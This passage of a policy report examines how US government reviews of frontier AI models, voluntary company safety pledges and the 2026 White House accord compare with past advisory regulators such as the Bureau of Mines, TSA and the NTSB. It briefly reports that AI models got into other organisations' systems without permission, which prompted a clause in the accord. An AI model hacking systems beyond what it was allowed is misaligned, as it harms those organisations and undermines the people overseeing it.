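OpenAI is the only participant that has identified itself. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". The government has not published results for Astra or any other model under the framework. Because companies may keep their participation private, silence from Anthropic or Google does not show that they declined.

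#### How much needs to be secret

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some of its methods classified, but she objects to secrecy about the rules. She points out that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed, so companies could work out their obligations even though officials kept their assessment methods secret. She argues that without published thresholds and deadlines, the outcome depends on relationships and politics.

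Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends keeping the government's model reviews secret. Nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government is not hiding a reliable safety test from the public. The main benefit of the reviews is early warning about what models can do, which a government would want to keep private if it bears on cyberattack and defence.

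This is a good reason to classify test questions and results, but a much weaker one for hiding how long a review takes, who decides, or how a company can challenge a decision. De Mooy's comparison with encryption also has a weakness, because anyone can count the bits in a key, whereas a model's hacking ability depends on the tests, the tools and the time it gets. A public threshold would need public tests, and developers could train models to stay just below it. With a rough public screen, such as the amount of computing used in training, companies would at least know when to ask.

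### White House officials move in

White House officials have also taken a direct part in running the center. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it with his department. A senior Commerce official told The Information about the arrangement in October, and Reuters relayed the account. The official said Lutnick had made the invitation six months earlier, around April 2026.

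Kratsios and Cairncross were apparently already involved when NIST announced three new agreements with developers in May. Cairncross was among the officials who told the center in June to stop publishing its assessments, and by then he was reportedly one of its managers.

The October report also described the plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. It did not name them. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions on AI. It is unclear whether the three have moved, or who would do their work at NIST.

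By then Trump had added another body. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its other leaders are:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
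- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office.

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. None of the people named in these announcements comes from NIST or the Commerce Department.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the accord the companies signed in September. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) linked the meeting to Clayton's force. CNA reported that the companies will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The center has no task in any of the reported milestones.

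Meta and Nvidia attended the White House meeting, although neither has announced an agreement with the center. Microsoft, which has an agreement, was not among the companies named as attending. The White House can evidently convene companies that have not signed agreements with the center.

### Whether closeness helps the center

A center with close ties to the White House might get models earlier and have more influence over what happens to them. The center seems to have had little say in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If its senior staff had worked beside Cairncross, they could have checked the report that alarmed officials and told those officials whether weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic later claimed. Developers would also find it harder to ignore a request from people who see the president's advisers every day.

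The same move could reduce the center's role and its independence. It would lose three leaders, and the remaining staff might run tests while others choose the models, interpret the results and decide what to publish. NIST's reputation rests on measurements that do not depend on who is in office. A customer would have less reason to trust a favourable result if the managers responsible for it also wanted to promote American AI or punish a particular company.

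The record since April contains some evidence that the center has both lost independence and gained influence, but the loss of independence is better documented. The May agreements may have resulted more from the prospect of compulsory review than from the center's new managers. One of those managers reportedly helped to halt the center's publications.

Working closely with other agencies also changes what developers are likely to share. In the bargaining model, developers risk more by refusing access, because the people asking can arrange a penalty, but they also risk more by granting it, because whatever they reveal reaches those same people. Some companies may respond by submitting models on request while volunteering less about how they work. That would weaken the tests, because the 2025 evaluations relied on extra help that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered, and such help is hard to get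 by pressure.

### The British arrangement

The UK institute also depends on a security agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, for some of its expertise. The centre advises British organisations on defending their networks and is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would build on the centre's knowledge. That September the two worked together on advice about how developers could accept reports of ways to bypass a model's safeguards, much as software companies accept bug reports.

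No published British rule puts GCHQ or its cyber centre in charge of choosing which models the government should examine before release. The institute is a civilian body and publishes its cyber evaluations of American models under its own name. Much of its communication with the cyber centre is confidential, so the centre may still influence those tests or ask the institute to withhold results without outsiders knowing. But the institute has so far kept a public role that its American counterpart has largely lost for American models.

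The American framework could also affect the British institute. Conner lists as an open question whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban during the 30-day review would give the institute less time with a model before launch. Astra is mildly reassuring, because OpenAI submitted it to the American review and the British institute also evaluated it.

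## Public pledges and whether they are kept

Groups of developers have also made public safety pledges to governments, usually beside a president or prime minister. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each joined four since July 2023. The pledges cover much more than testing, but they mostly leave it to the companies to show that they have kept them.

### How a pledge differs from an agreement

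An agreement with the US center has two parties, and both know its terms. If a developer holds back a model, the center can at least point to the text and call someone at the company. In a pledge, many companies make the same promises to a head of government or to the public. Anyone can read the text, which is often only a page or two long, but no evaluation office is a party to it and nobody is responsible for checking whether the companies keep their promises.

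Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a test of accountability from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Under this test, outsiders must be able to see what a company does, a competent body must be able to make the company justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. An agreement can partly meet the first two conditions, because the center's staff work with the model and can question its developers. A pledge on its own meets none of the three, although journalists and legislators sometimes step in. Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design among six ways of governing AI, but includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

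### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with each other and governments, protect model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

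The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company could release a weaker model untested without breaking its pledge. The September version instead set the threshold at each company's own best model, so it also covered companies behind the leaders.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

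Companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The seven original companies averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly measure what companies would have done without any pledge.

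The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which a thief could copy to run the model without its safeguards. The paper gives the average as 23 per cent in one place and 17 per cent in another, apparently because Palantir gets full marks in the table and zero in the summary. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34 per cent) and on testing (35 per cent). They averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated content, but half of them got full marks because they made no model that produces sound or images.

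Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, both through their agreements with the US center. Membership of NIST's AI consortium did not count, because the researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through it. Google and Microsoft would presumably earn the point now that they have agreements too.

A company that scored zero on a commitment in this study may still have kept it. The researchers used only what each company had chosen to publish, and only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well without saying how, because the details could help a thief.

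The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had not defined what would be enough. Companies also used this vagueness. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only non-public information.

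### Bletchley, Seoul and the dispute over British access

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading developers backed a plan for state institutes to help test new models before and after release. The plan did not specify which models the institutes would test, how many days they would have, or what kind of access they would get.

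Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had still not let the UK institute test a model before release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to that. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Two months later, Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The companies had been slow, but the Bletchley plan had no start date, so they could say they were still working out how to implement it.

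At a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a pledge, including Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. They promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. They also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

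Each company decides for itself which risks are too great. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2, which refused none of the US center's step-by-step hacking tasks. Even if an outsider considers that decision reckless, the pledge alone is not enough to show that Z.ai broke its promise.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published a first, short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was honouring its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK institute.

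Google's reply does not by itself show that the institute had the model before 25 March, but the Seoul pledge did not require Google to share it by then. Signers had promised to explain how, if at all, governments were involved in assessing their models, so a company could comply by explaining that they were not. The Bletchley plan did cover testing before release, but there was no agreed definition of a release. The safety document was three weeks late if an experimental version counts as a release, but Google could still call it early if not.

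### The White House accord of 2026

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives were the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

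Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor its models during training and use for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
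- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

Recent incidents prompted the clause about hacking. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported test incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

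Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it as it stands. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely advertised an audit might still face a case. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei said at the signing that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

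The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, two months after the signing. By 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement that CNA carried, they will form the internal teams, hire the external auditors and announce a process for putting their internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

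No published account of the accord gives the US center a role in it. Kumari's *US AI accord* says the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to set standards, although the first task on the center's own list is helping industry develop voluntary standards. The center's staff could still advise in private, since the White House had recently asked some of the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

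Leaving the standards to the companies also exposes them to legal risk. Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### What makes a pledge checkable

In 2023 the companies committed "generally" to several aims, including "protecting children". In December 2026 the signers of the accord agreed to "hire an external auditor". An outsider could check the second promise more easily because it names a specific action.

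| | "Protecting children" (2023) | "Hire an external auditor" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Not defined | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| Deadline | None | 31 December 2026 |
| What would show a breach | Unclear, since almost any helpful step could count | No auditor in place on 1 January 2027 |
| Who can tell | Anyone, but each by their own standard | The company and the auditor, and the public if either discloses it |

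The promise about auditors is easy to check, but a company could keep it with little effort by hiring a friendly firm for a week and showing it a few documents before the deadline. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended. The company decides what the controls are meant to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working.

Precise pledges also help little if nobody outside the company can see what it did to meet them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, describing what they did about each commitment and what they changed because of it. Anthropic already publishes a web page matching its commitments to its actions. Such a page makes a company's claims easier to test, although the company still writes it.

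The researchers also want commitments tailored to each company. Promises to guard model weights meant little for 2023 signers that mostly did not develop models. The White House tailored its 2024 pledges on sexual abuse images better. Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platforms.

The Bletchley plan could have been checkable if each developer had also promised to give the UK institute every new flagship model at least 14 days before anyone outside the company could use it, and to publish the handover date. Google and its critics could then have compared that date with 25 March. Such a promise would not have guaranteed a good test, and developers might have refused to make it. Pledges that many companies sign tend to be vague partly because developers may refuse more specific ones.

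### The case for pledges

Supporters of the 2023 commitments saw them as a beginning. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety welcomed them as a step towards public accountability and hoped that binding measures would follow. A pledge also gives critics a standard the company has set for itself. The British parliamentarians could accuse Google of breaking its word, which was more awkward for the company than being accused of not following their advice, and Google felt the need to answer.

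Pledges can also make a later law easier to pass. In Seoul, companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. California's SB 53 now requires a similar document from large developers, including those that never signed the pledge. Lawmakers could reasonably argue that they were asking most of the industry to do what the leading companies had already promised. California might have passed the law without the Seoul pledge, but companies that had already written such a document could less easily argue that the requirement was too costly.

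The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* reported in 2023 that the Biden administration was preparing an executive order alongside the companies' voluntary commitments. The order included reporting requirements for the largest developers. The companies had intended their commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, but Trump revoked the order and left the commitments in place.

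A pledge can also give politicians a reason to put off legislation. Trump has resisted new AI rules and presented the 2026 accord as "self-policing". The signers accepted only that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law "over time". A bill already in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, contains many of the accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring. Its supporters can now point to six leading companies that have accepted those principles, though opponents can respond that the companies are already following them.

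## Earlier federal offices that could advise but not order

Some federal offices have tried to make dangerous industries safer by giving advice. The Bureau of Mines studied explosions but at first had no authority to inspect mines. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) offered pipeline companies security reviews that they could decline. In both cases, the government turned to compulsion after a disaster. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, still cannot order anyone to follow its advice, but most of its recommendations result in changes it accepts.

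### The Bureau of Mines

Coal mining killed more than 2,000 Americans a year in the decade before 1910. Congress had left regulation to the states, and the one federal mine safety law, passed in 1891, covered only the territories. In 1910 Congress created the Bureau of Mines inside the Interior Department. The bureau conducted safety research and investigations but had no authority to inspect mines, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*.

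Congress deliberately limited the Bureau of Mines. The statute denied its employees "any right or authority" over the inspection of mines, according to Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Act of 1910*. Industry advocates, led by a former governor of West Virginia, had proposed a research bureau that would make scientific recommendations to mine operators. The project, which is critical of industry, argues that the Bureau cared far more about productivity than accidents.

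The Bureau did useful safety research. Many operators doubted that coal dust could explode without gas, so in 1911 the Bureau publicly set off a dust explosion in an experimental mine near Pittsburgh. It later urged operators to spread powdered limestone, which stops coal dust from carrying a flame through the tunnels, but they were free to ignore this advice.

In 1941 Congress gave federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines without setting any safety rules for them to apply. Inspectors could observe and report hazards such as dust, but they could not order mine operators to fix them.

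#### Centralia

On 25 March 1947, coal dust exploded in the Centralia No. 5 mine in Illinois and killed 111 men. Federal inspectors had been reporting dangerous dust there since 1942, and the state inspector, Driscoll Scanlan, had also reported it repeatedly. A year before the explosion, officers of the local miners' union had written to the governor, begging him to make the state enforce its mining laws.

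The Bureau's inspectors had no power to close the mine, but other officials could have closed it. President Truman had seized the soft-coal mines in May 1946 to end a strike, so the Interior Department, which oversaw the Bureau, was formally in charge of Centralia when it exploded. The department had agreed on a safety code with the union but left the company's managers in place, and neither the department nor the state of Illinois shut the mine.

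That summer Congress passed the first federal safety standards for soft-coal mines. Inspectors could notify the operator and the state of a violation, but no penalty followed, and the standards expired after a year.

#### Limited powers, then full ones

In December 1951 an explosion at another Illinois mine, in West Frankfort, killed 119 men. The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act of 1952 then required annual inspections of certain underground mines. It also let inspectors order miners out when they were in imminent danger or when an operator failed to correct less serious violations, according to MSHA's archived fact sheet *Legislative History*.

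Operators faced a civil penalty for defying such an order or keeping an inspector out, but not for breaking a safety standard alone. The act exempted surface mines and mines with fewer than 15 workers, and Congress did not extend it to small underground mines until 1966.

Mines for metals and other minerals went through a similar sequence more quickly. Federal officials gained the right to enter them in 1961 for a study of accidents and health hazards. In 1966 Congress authorized both advisory and mandatory standards for these mines and let inspectors order miners to withdraw.

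In November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 coal miners. Mining Monthly's *MSHA marks act* reports that Richard Nixon signed a much stronger coal act on 30 December 1969, and that Hilda Solis, a later labor secretary, said the disaster changed the course of mine safety. The new law covered surface mines too, and required four inspections a year underground and two on the surface, fines for all violations, and criminal penalties for wilful ones. Annual fines rose from $100,000 in 1970 to more than $8.5 million by 1976, according to the trade magazine Coal Age.

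The Bureau did not keep these powers for long. Because it was also responsible for developing the country's mineral resources, the interior secretary moved enforcement to a separate agency in 1973 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. In 1977 Congress moved enforcement from the Interior Department to the Labor Department and set up an independent commission to hear appeals.

#### What happened to the death rate

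Federal counts of coal mining deaths allow a rough comparison of these periods.

| Year | Legal position | Deaths | Miners | Deaths per 1,000 miners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Bureau created, with no right to inspect | 2,821 | 725,000 | 3.9 |
| 1941 | Inspectors gain entry | 1,266 | 547,000 | 2.3 |
| 1947 | Standards without penalties | 1,158 | 490,000 | 2.4 |
| 1952 | Limited enforcement begins | 548 | 401,000 | 1.4 |
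| 1969 | Full enforcement enacted | 203 | 133,000 | 1.5 |
| 1977 | Enforcement moves to the Labor Department | 139 | 238,000 | 0.6 |

The death rate fell by about 40 per cent while the Bureau had no right of entry, and by about 40 per cent again between 1947 and 1952, before inspectors could penalise anyone. The figures therefore do not show that only enforcement saves lives. The Bureau's research may have contributed, since it promoted safer explosives, limestone dust and, in the late 1940s, steel bolts that hold up a mine roof. State laws and workers' compensation, which made accidents more expensive for employers, probably helped as well. Mines also worked fewer days in 1952 than in 1947, so each miner spent less time at risk.

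The evidence for enforcement is better for the years after 1969. The death rate among coal miners was no lower in 1969 than in 1952, after 17 years of limited powers, but it then fell by about 60 per cent in eight years under the full regime. However, mining was moving to the surface in those years, where there is no risk of roof falls. The official count of miners also began to include office workers in 1973, which lowers the rate without making mines safer. Starting the comparison in 1968, the year of the Farmington disaster, makes the later improvement look larger, because 311 coal miners died that year, or about 2.3 per 1,000.

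Enforcement probably saved lives after 1969, though these figures cannot show how many. They also do not rule out that advice saved many lives before then. Advice clearly failed at mines like Centralia, where managers knew about the danger and did not remove it.

### TSA and the pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for the security of more than 2.7 million miles of American pipeline. Unlike the early Bureau of Mines, it had the power to make rules. A 2007 law required the government to send pipeline operators security recommendations and to issue regulations if it considered them appropriate. TSA issued voluntary guidelines in 2011 but no regulations.

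The Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) Pipeline Security Branch used two kinds of review to check whether pipeline operators followed the agency's guidelines. In one, staff examined a company's policies and procedures, and in the other, they visited important sites such as pumping stations. Operators could decline either review, but TSA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that none ever had.

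GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) shows that the perfect record meant little. The branch had 14 staff in fiscal 2013, one in 2014 and six from 2015 onwards. It completed no company reviews in 2014, which officials blamed on a reorganisation and on travel restrictions during federal budget cuts. In the first ten months of fiscal 2018 it completed 23, a pace that would cover the 100 most important pipeline systems in about two years. But six of the ten operators GAO interviewed thought a lack of cybersecurity expertise could keep TSA from fully assessing cybersecurity in its reviews.

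Operators also had a good deal of control over what TSA inspected. TSA visited only sites the operator had identified as critical, and the operators of at least 34 of the top 100 systems said they had none. The guidelines were vague enough to allow this. One test was whether damage to a site could "cause mass casualties", which one operator thought could mean either a fixed number of people or enough to overwhelm the local health department. Another operator wrote its own criteria and found two more critical sites.

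Three of the ten operators told GAO that some companies might be taking advantage of the vagueness to avoid inspections. TSA answered that companies knew their own systems best, that those reporting no critical sites had enough spare capacity to keep operating if they lost any one site, and that its staff had questioned them closely. Each explanation could be true of some companies, but TSA couldn't tell which applied to a given company without a consistent definition of a critical site.

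The branch also stopped tracking some of its own advice. In 2010, GAO told TSA to record whether companies followed its recommendations. TSA built databases to do so, and GAO marked the problem as solved in 2012. In 2014 the branch, down to one employee, stopped recording recommendations from its company reviews, and it did not resume when its staff grew to six. By 2018 it could not say whether companies had followed more than five years of those recommendations. Its records of site visits were more complete and showed that operators had improved their security training and their coordination with the police.

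The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations but called the finding of "significant weaknesses" an "unfortunate mischaracterization", according to E&E News' *TSA’s oversight isn’t ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*.

#### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the East Coast, found that criminals had locked some of its business computers for ransom. The company shut the whole pipeline as a precaution and did not restart it until 12 May. Drivers emptied filling stations across the Southeast. Colonial paid the attackers about $4.4 million. They had got in with a stolen password to an old remote-access account without two-factor authentication.

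TSA had been asking Colonial since 2020 to take part in a detailed review of its computer security. Colonial postponed the review because of the pandemic and a move to new headquarters. By the time its chief executive, Joseph Blount, appeared before Congress in June 2021, the company had agreed to a date in late July. Blount maintained that Colonial had never refused the review, which was correct by TSA's standard because the agency did not count repeated postponement as refusal.

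It is uncertain whether the review would have prevented the attack. Reviewers might have noticed the old account, but Colonial had not realised that anyone could still use it. The reviewers would also have needed to persuade Colonial to act on their findings, and TSA was poor at checking whether companies did.

Within three weeks TSA issued a binding directive without waiting for a new law, and a second followed in July. Together they required much of what Colonial had been free to postpone. Under the first, the most important pipeline operators had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator whom the government could reach at any time, and compare their security with TSA's guidelines. The second required specific defences against ransomware, a recovery plan, and a review of each operator's network design.

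Pipeline operators complained that TSA's July rules were too rigid and did not suit the equipment that runs a pipeline. A year later, TSA rewrote them to specify the results it wanted and let companies choose how to achieve them. An agency short of technical staff can write bad rules as well as conduct weak reviews. TSA might have written better rules if it had started before the emergency.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

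The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It then sends recommendations to the federal agencies, states, manufacturers or trade associations that could prevent similar accidents. It has no authority to regulate transport or bring enforcement action, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). By September 2025 it had issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients.

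The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can recommend safety changes but not order them, and a recent case shows a manufacturer following its advice. In September 2022, a de Havilland Otter seaplane dived into the water off Washington State, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. Investigators found that a small ring was missing from the mechanism that controls the plane's pitch, which had let the mechanism unscrew in flight. The board recommended clearer maintenance instructions, and the manufacturer rewrote its manual and told mechanics to fit a new ring every time they take the mechanism apart. The board closed three of its recommendations as satisfied in April 2026, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, a step that usually takes several years to reach.

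#### How many recommendations succeed

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) closed 113 recommendations in 2025 after satisfactory responses and 12 after unsatisfactory ones, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That is a success rate of 90 per cent. The board's website lists 67 and 9 for that year, a rate of 88 per cent, probably because it counts recommendations with several recipients differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, puts its own agreement with the board at about 80 per cent, as Pimentel reported in *Flying* magazine.

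These rates overstate the board's success because they leave out open recommendations. In 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, closed five recommendations to the board's satisfaction and none to its dissatisfaction, for a perfect score. But it also had 62 open recommendations to which the board considered its response unacceptable. The FAA had 60, and the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 altogether. Across all recipients, 1,143 recommendations were open in September 2025, though many were simply recent.

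An adopted recommendation does not necessarily save lives, either. The NTSB's *Draft Fiscal Years 2026–2030 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the goals in the board's previous strategic plan did not let it measure the effect of its investigations on its mission. Even so, the board has plainly persuaded many companies and regulators to do things it could not order.

#### Why people listen

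The board began in 1967 inside the Transportation Department, whose agencies it often has to criticise. Congress made it fully independent in 1974. The president nominates its five members for five-year terms and the Senate confirms them. This did not stop Donald Trump from removing the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, well before his term ended. A tight budget also limits the board's independence by making it rely on the FAA for help with investigations, as Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* points out.

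Investigators can compel evidence by subpoena, so a company cannot end an investigation by declining to take part. Most companies cooperate anyway. The board invites manufacturers and airlines to lend their specialists, who know the equipment better than government employees do. In exchange, the companies accept that only the board may release information about the investigation.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing plane over Oregon. Two months later, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told senators that Boeing had still not given investigators the names of the workers who might have removed and refitted the panel. Boeing supplied names within hours. That June, after a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information.

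The board puts its factual evidence in a public file and publishes its conclusions. A regulator that rejects a recommendation therefore does so publicly, and the press, the victims' families and Congress can read why the board made it.

The transportation secretary also has a legal duty, under section 1135 of title 49 of the US Code, to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The answer must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for what it accepts and detailed reasons for what it refuses. The department must make the answer public and report to Congress every year on its progress. Manufacturers and most other recipients have no such duty. In fiscal 2025, the board's staff sent 138 emails and made calls to follow up with recipients who had not responded.

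Finally, the board can usually address its recommendations to a regulator. In 2025 five fires broke out on an ageing type of train in the Philadelphia area, two of them after the operator had tried to fix the problem. The board issued urgent recommendations to the operator on 30 September. Within days the Federal Railroad Administration, which has the power to give railways orders, issued an emergency order.

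#### Fifty years for a braking system

In 1969 two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. In response, the National Transportation Safety Board called in 1970 for a system that would automatically stop a train if its crew missed a signal. Railways objected to the cost, and regulators did not require the system. The board repeated its recommendation for decades as collisions continued.

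In September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The following month, Congress required railways to install automatic braking on the main passenger routes and some freight routes by 2015, a deadline it later extended. Railways finished installing the system at the end of 2020. The National Transportation Safety Board counts about 150 accidents and 300 deaths since 1969 that automatic braking could have prevented.

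The board's investigations kept the proposal under consideration and gave Congress a finished solution when it finally wanted one. But overcoming the industry's objections also took a disaster and a law.

Something similar may be happening in aviation. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB made urgent recommendations about the local airspace, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. Wider changes needed Congress to act. Funk (2026) reported in *Revised House aviation safety bill wins NTSB support* that the board backed a revised House bill in March 2026, while the victims' families wanted firmer deadlines. The House passed a bill in April, but Congress left for its August recess without a final version, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026).

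### What set the safety board apart

| | Bureau of Mines, 1910–1940 | TSA pipeline branch, until May 2021 | Safety board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | With the owner's permission | With the operator's agreement | By law, with subpoenas |
| Publication | General research | Guidelines, but not the results of individual reviews | Evidence, findings and recommendations |
| Independence | Part of a department that also developed mining | Part of the department that could regulate pipelines | Separate from the agencies it advises |
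| Regulator able to act | State governments | TSA itself, which chose not to | Usually a federal agency |

None of these advantages seems enough without the others. Federal inspectors could enter the Centralia mine for six years before it exploded. TSA could have regulated pipelines all along, but it had little reliable information about which companies needed regulating. The safety board can get evidence and publish it, and a regulator can then turn its advice into a rule.

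Apart from its legal position, the board benefits from usually arriving after a crash, when people have died, the public is paying attention, and no one can deny the danger. The Bureau of Mines and TSA had to ask companies to spend money on preventing disasters that had not happened yet. The board also has far more resources than the pipeline branch ever had, with 416 employees and $145 million a year. Three cases are too few to tell how much of the board's success comes from its legal position and how much from its timing or budget.

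The US center resembles the early Bureau of Mines when it needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the pipeline branch when the developer decides which models to offer. It has no subpoena power, nobody has a known duty to answer its findings, and its parent department promotes the industry. But unlike the early Bureau, which could not enter any private mine without its owner's consent, the center can download an open-weight model without asking. A mine inspector who found coal dust knew what to recommend, while AI evaluators are still working out how to measure some of the dangers they look for. The harm can also be harder to trace, because a mine explosion kills people in one place and leaves evidence, while someone far away can use a model to do harm that nobody ever connects to it.

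## Earlier voluntary programmes and their measured effects

Companies that join a voluntary programme are often already improving. This selection effect can make the programme look more effective than it is, so measuring its effect requires data on companies that stayed out. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had such data for its 33/50 programme, which asked firms to cut toxic releases in the early 1990s, but economists still disagree about how much the programme achieved. Two other federal programmes attracted many companies but left much weaker evidence. In one, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) exempts good workplaces from routine inspections. In the other, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews genetically engineered crops when developers ask it to.

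### The 33/50 programme

The EPA launched the 33/50 programme in 1991 to reduce releases of 17 chemicals, including benzene, lead, mercury and several solvents. The programme was named for its targets, which were to cut national releases by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995, measured from 1988. It counted waste that factories sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal as releases. The EPA could track progress because factories already had to report these quantities to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory.

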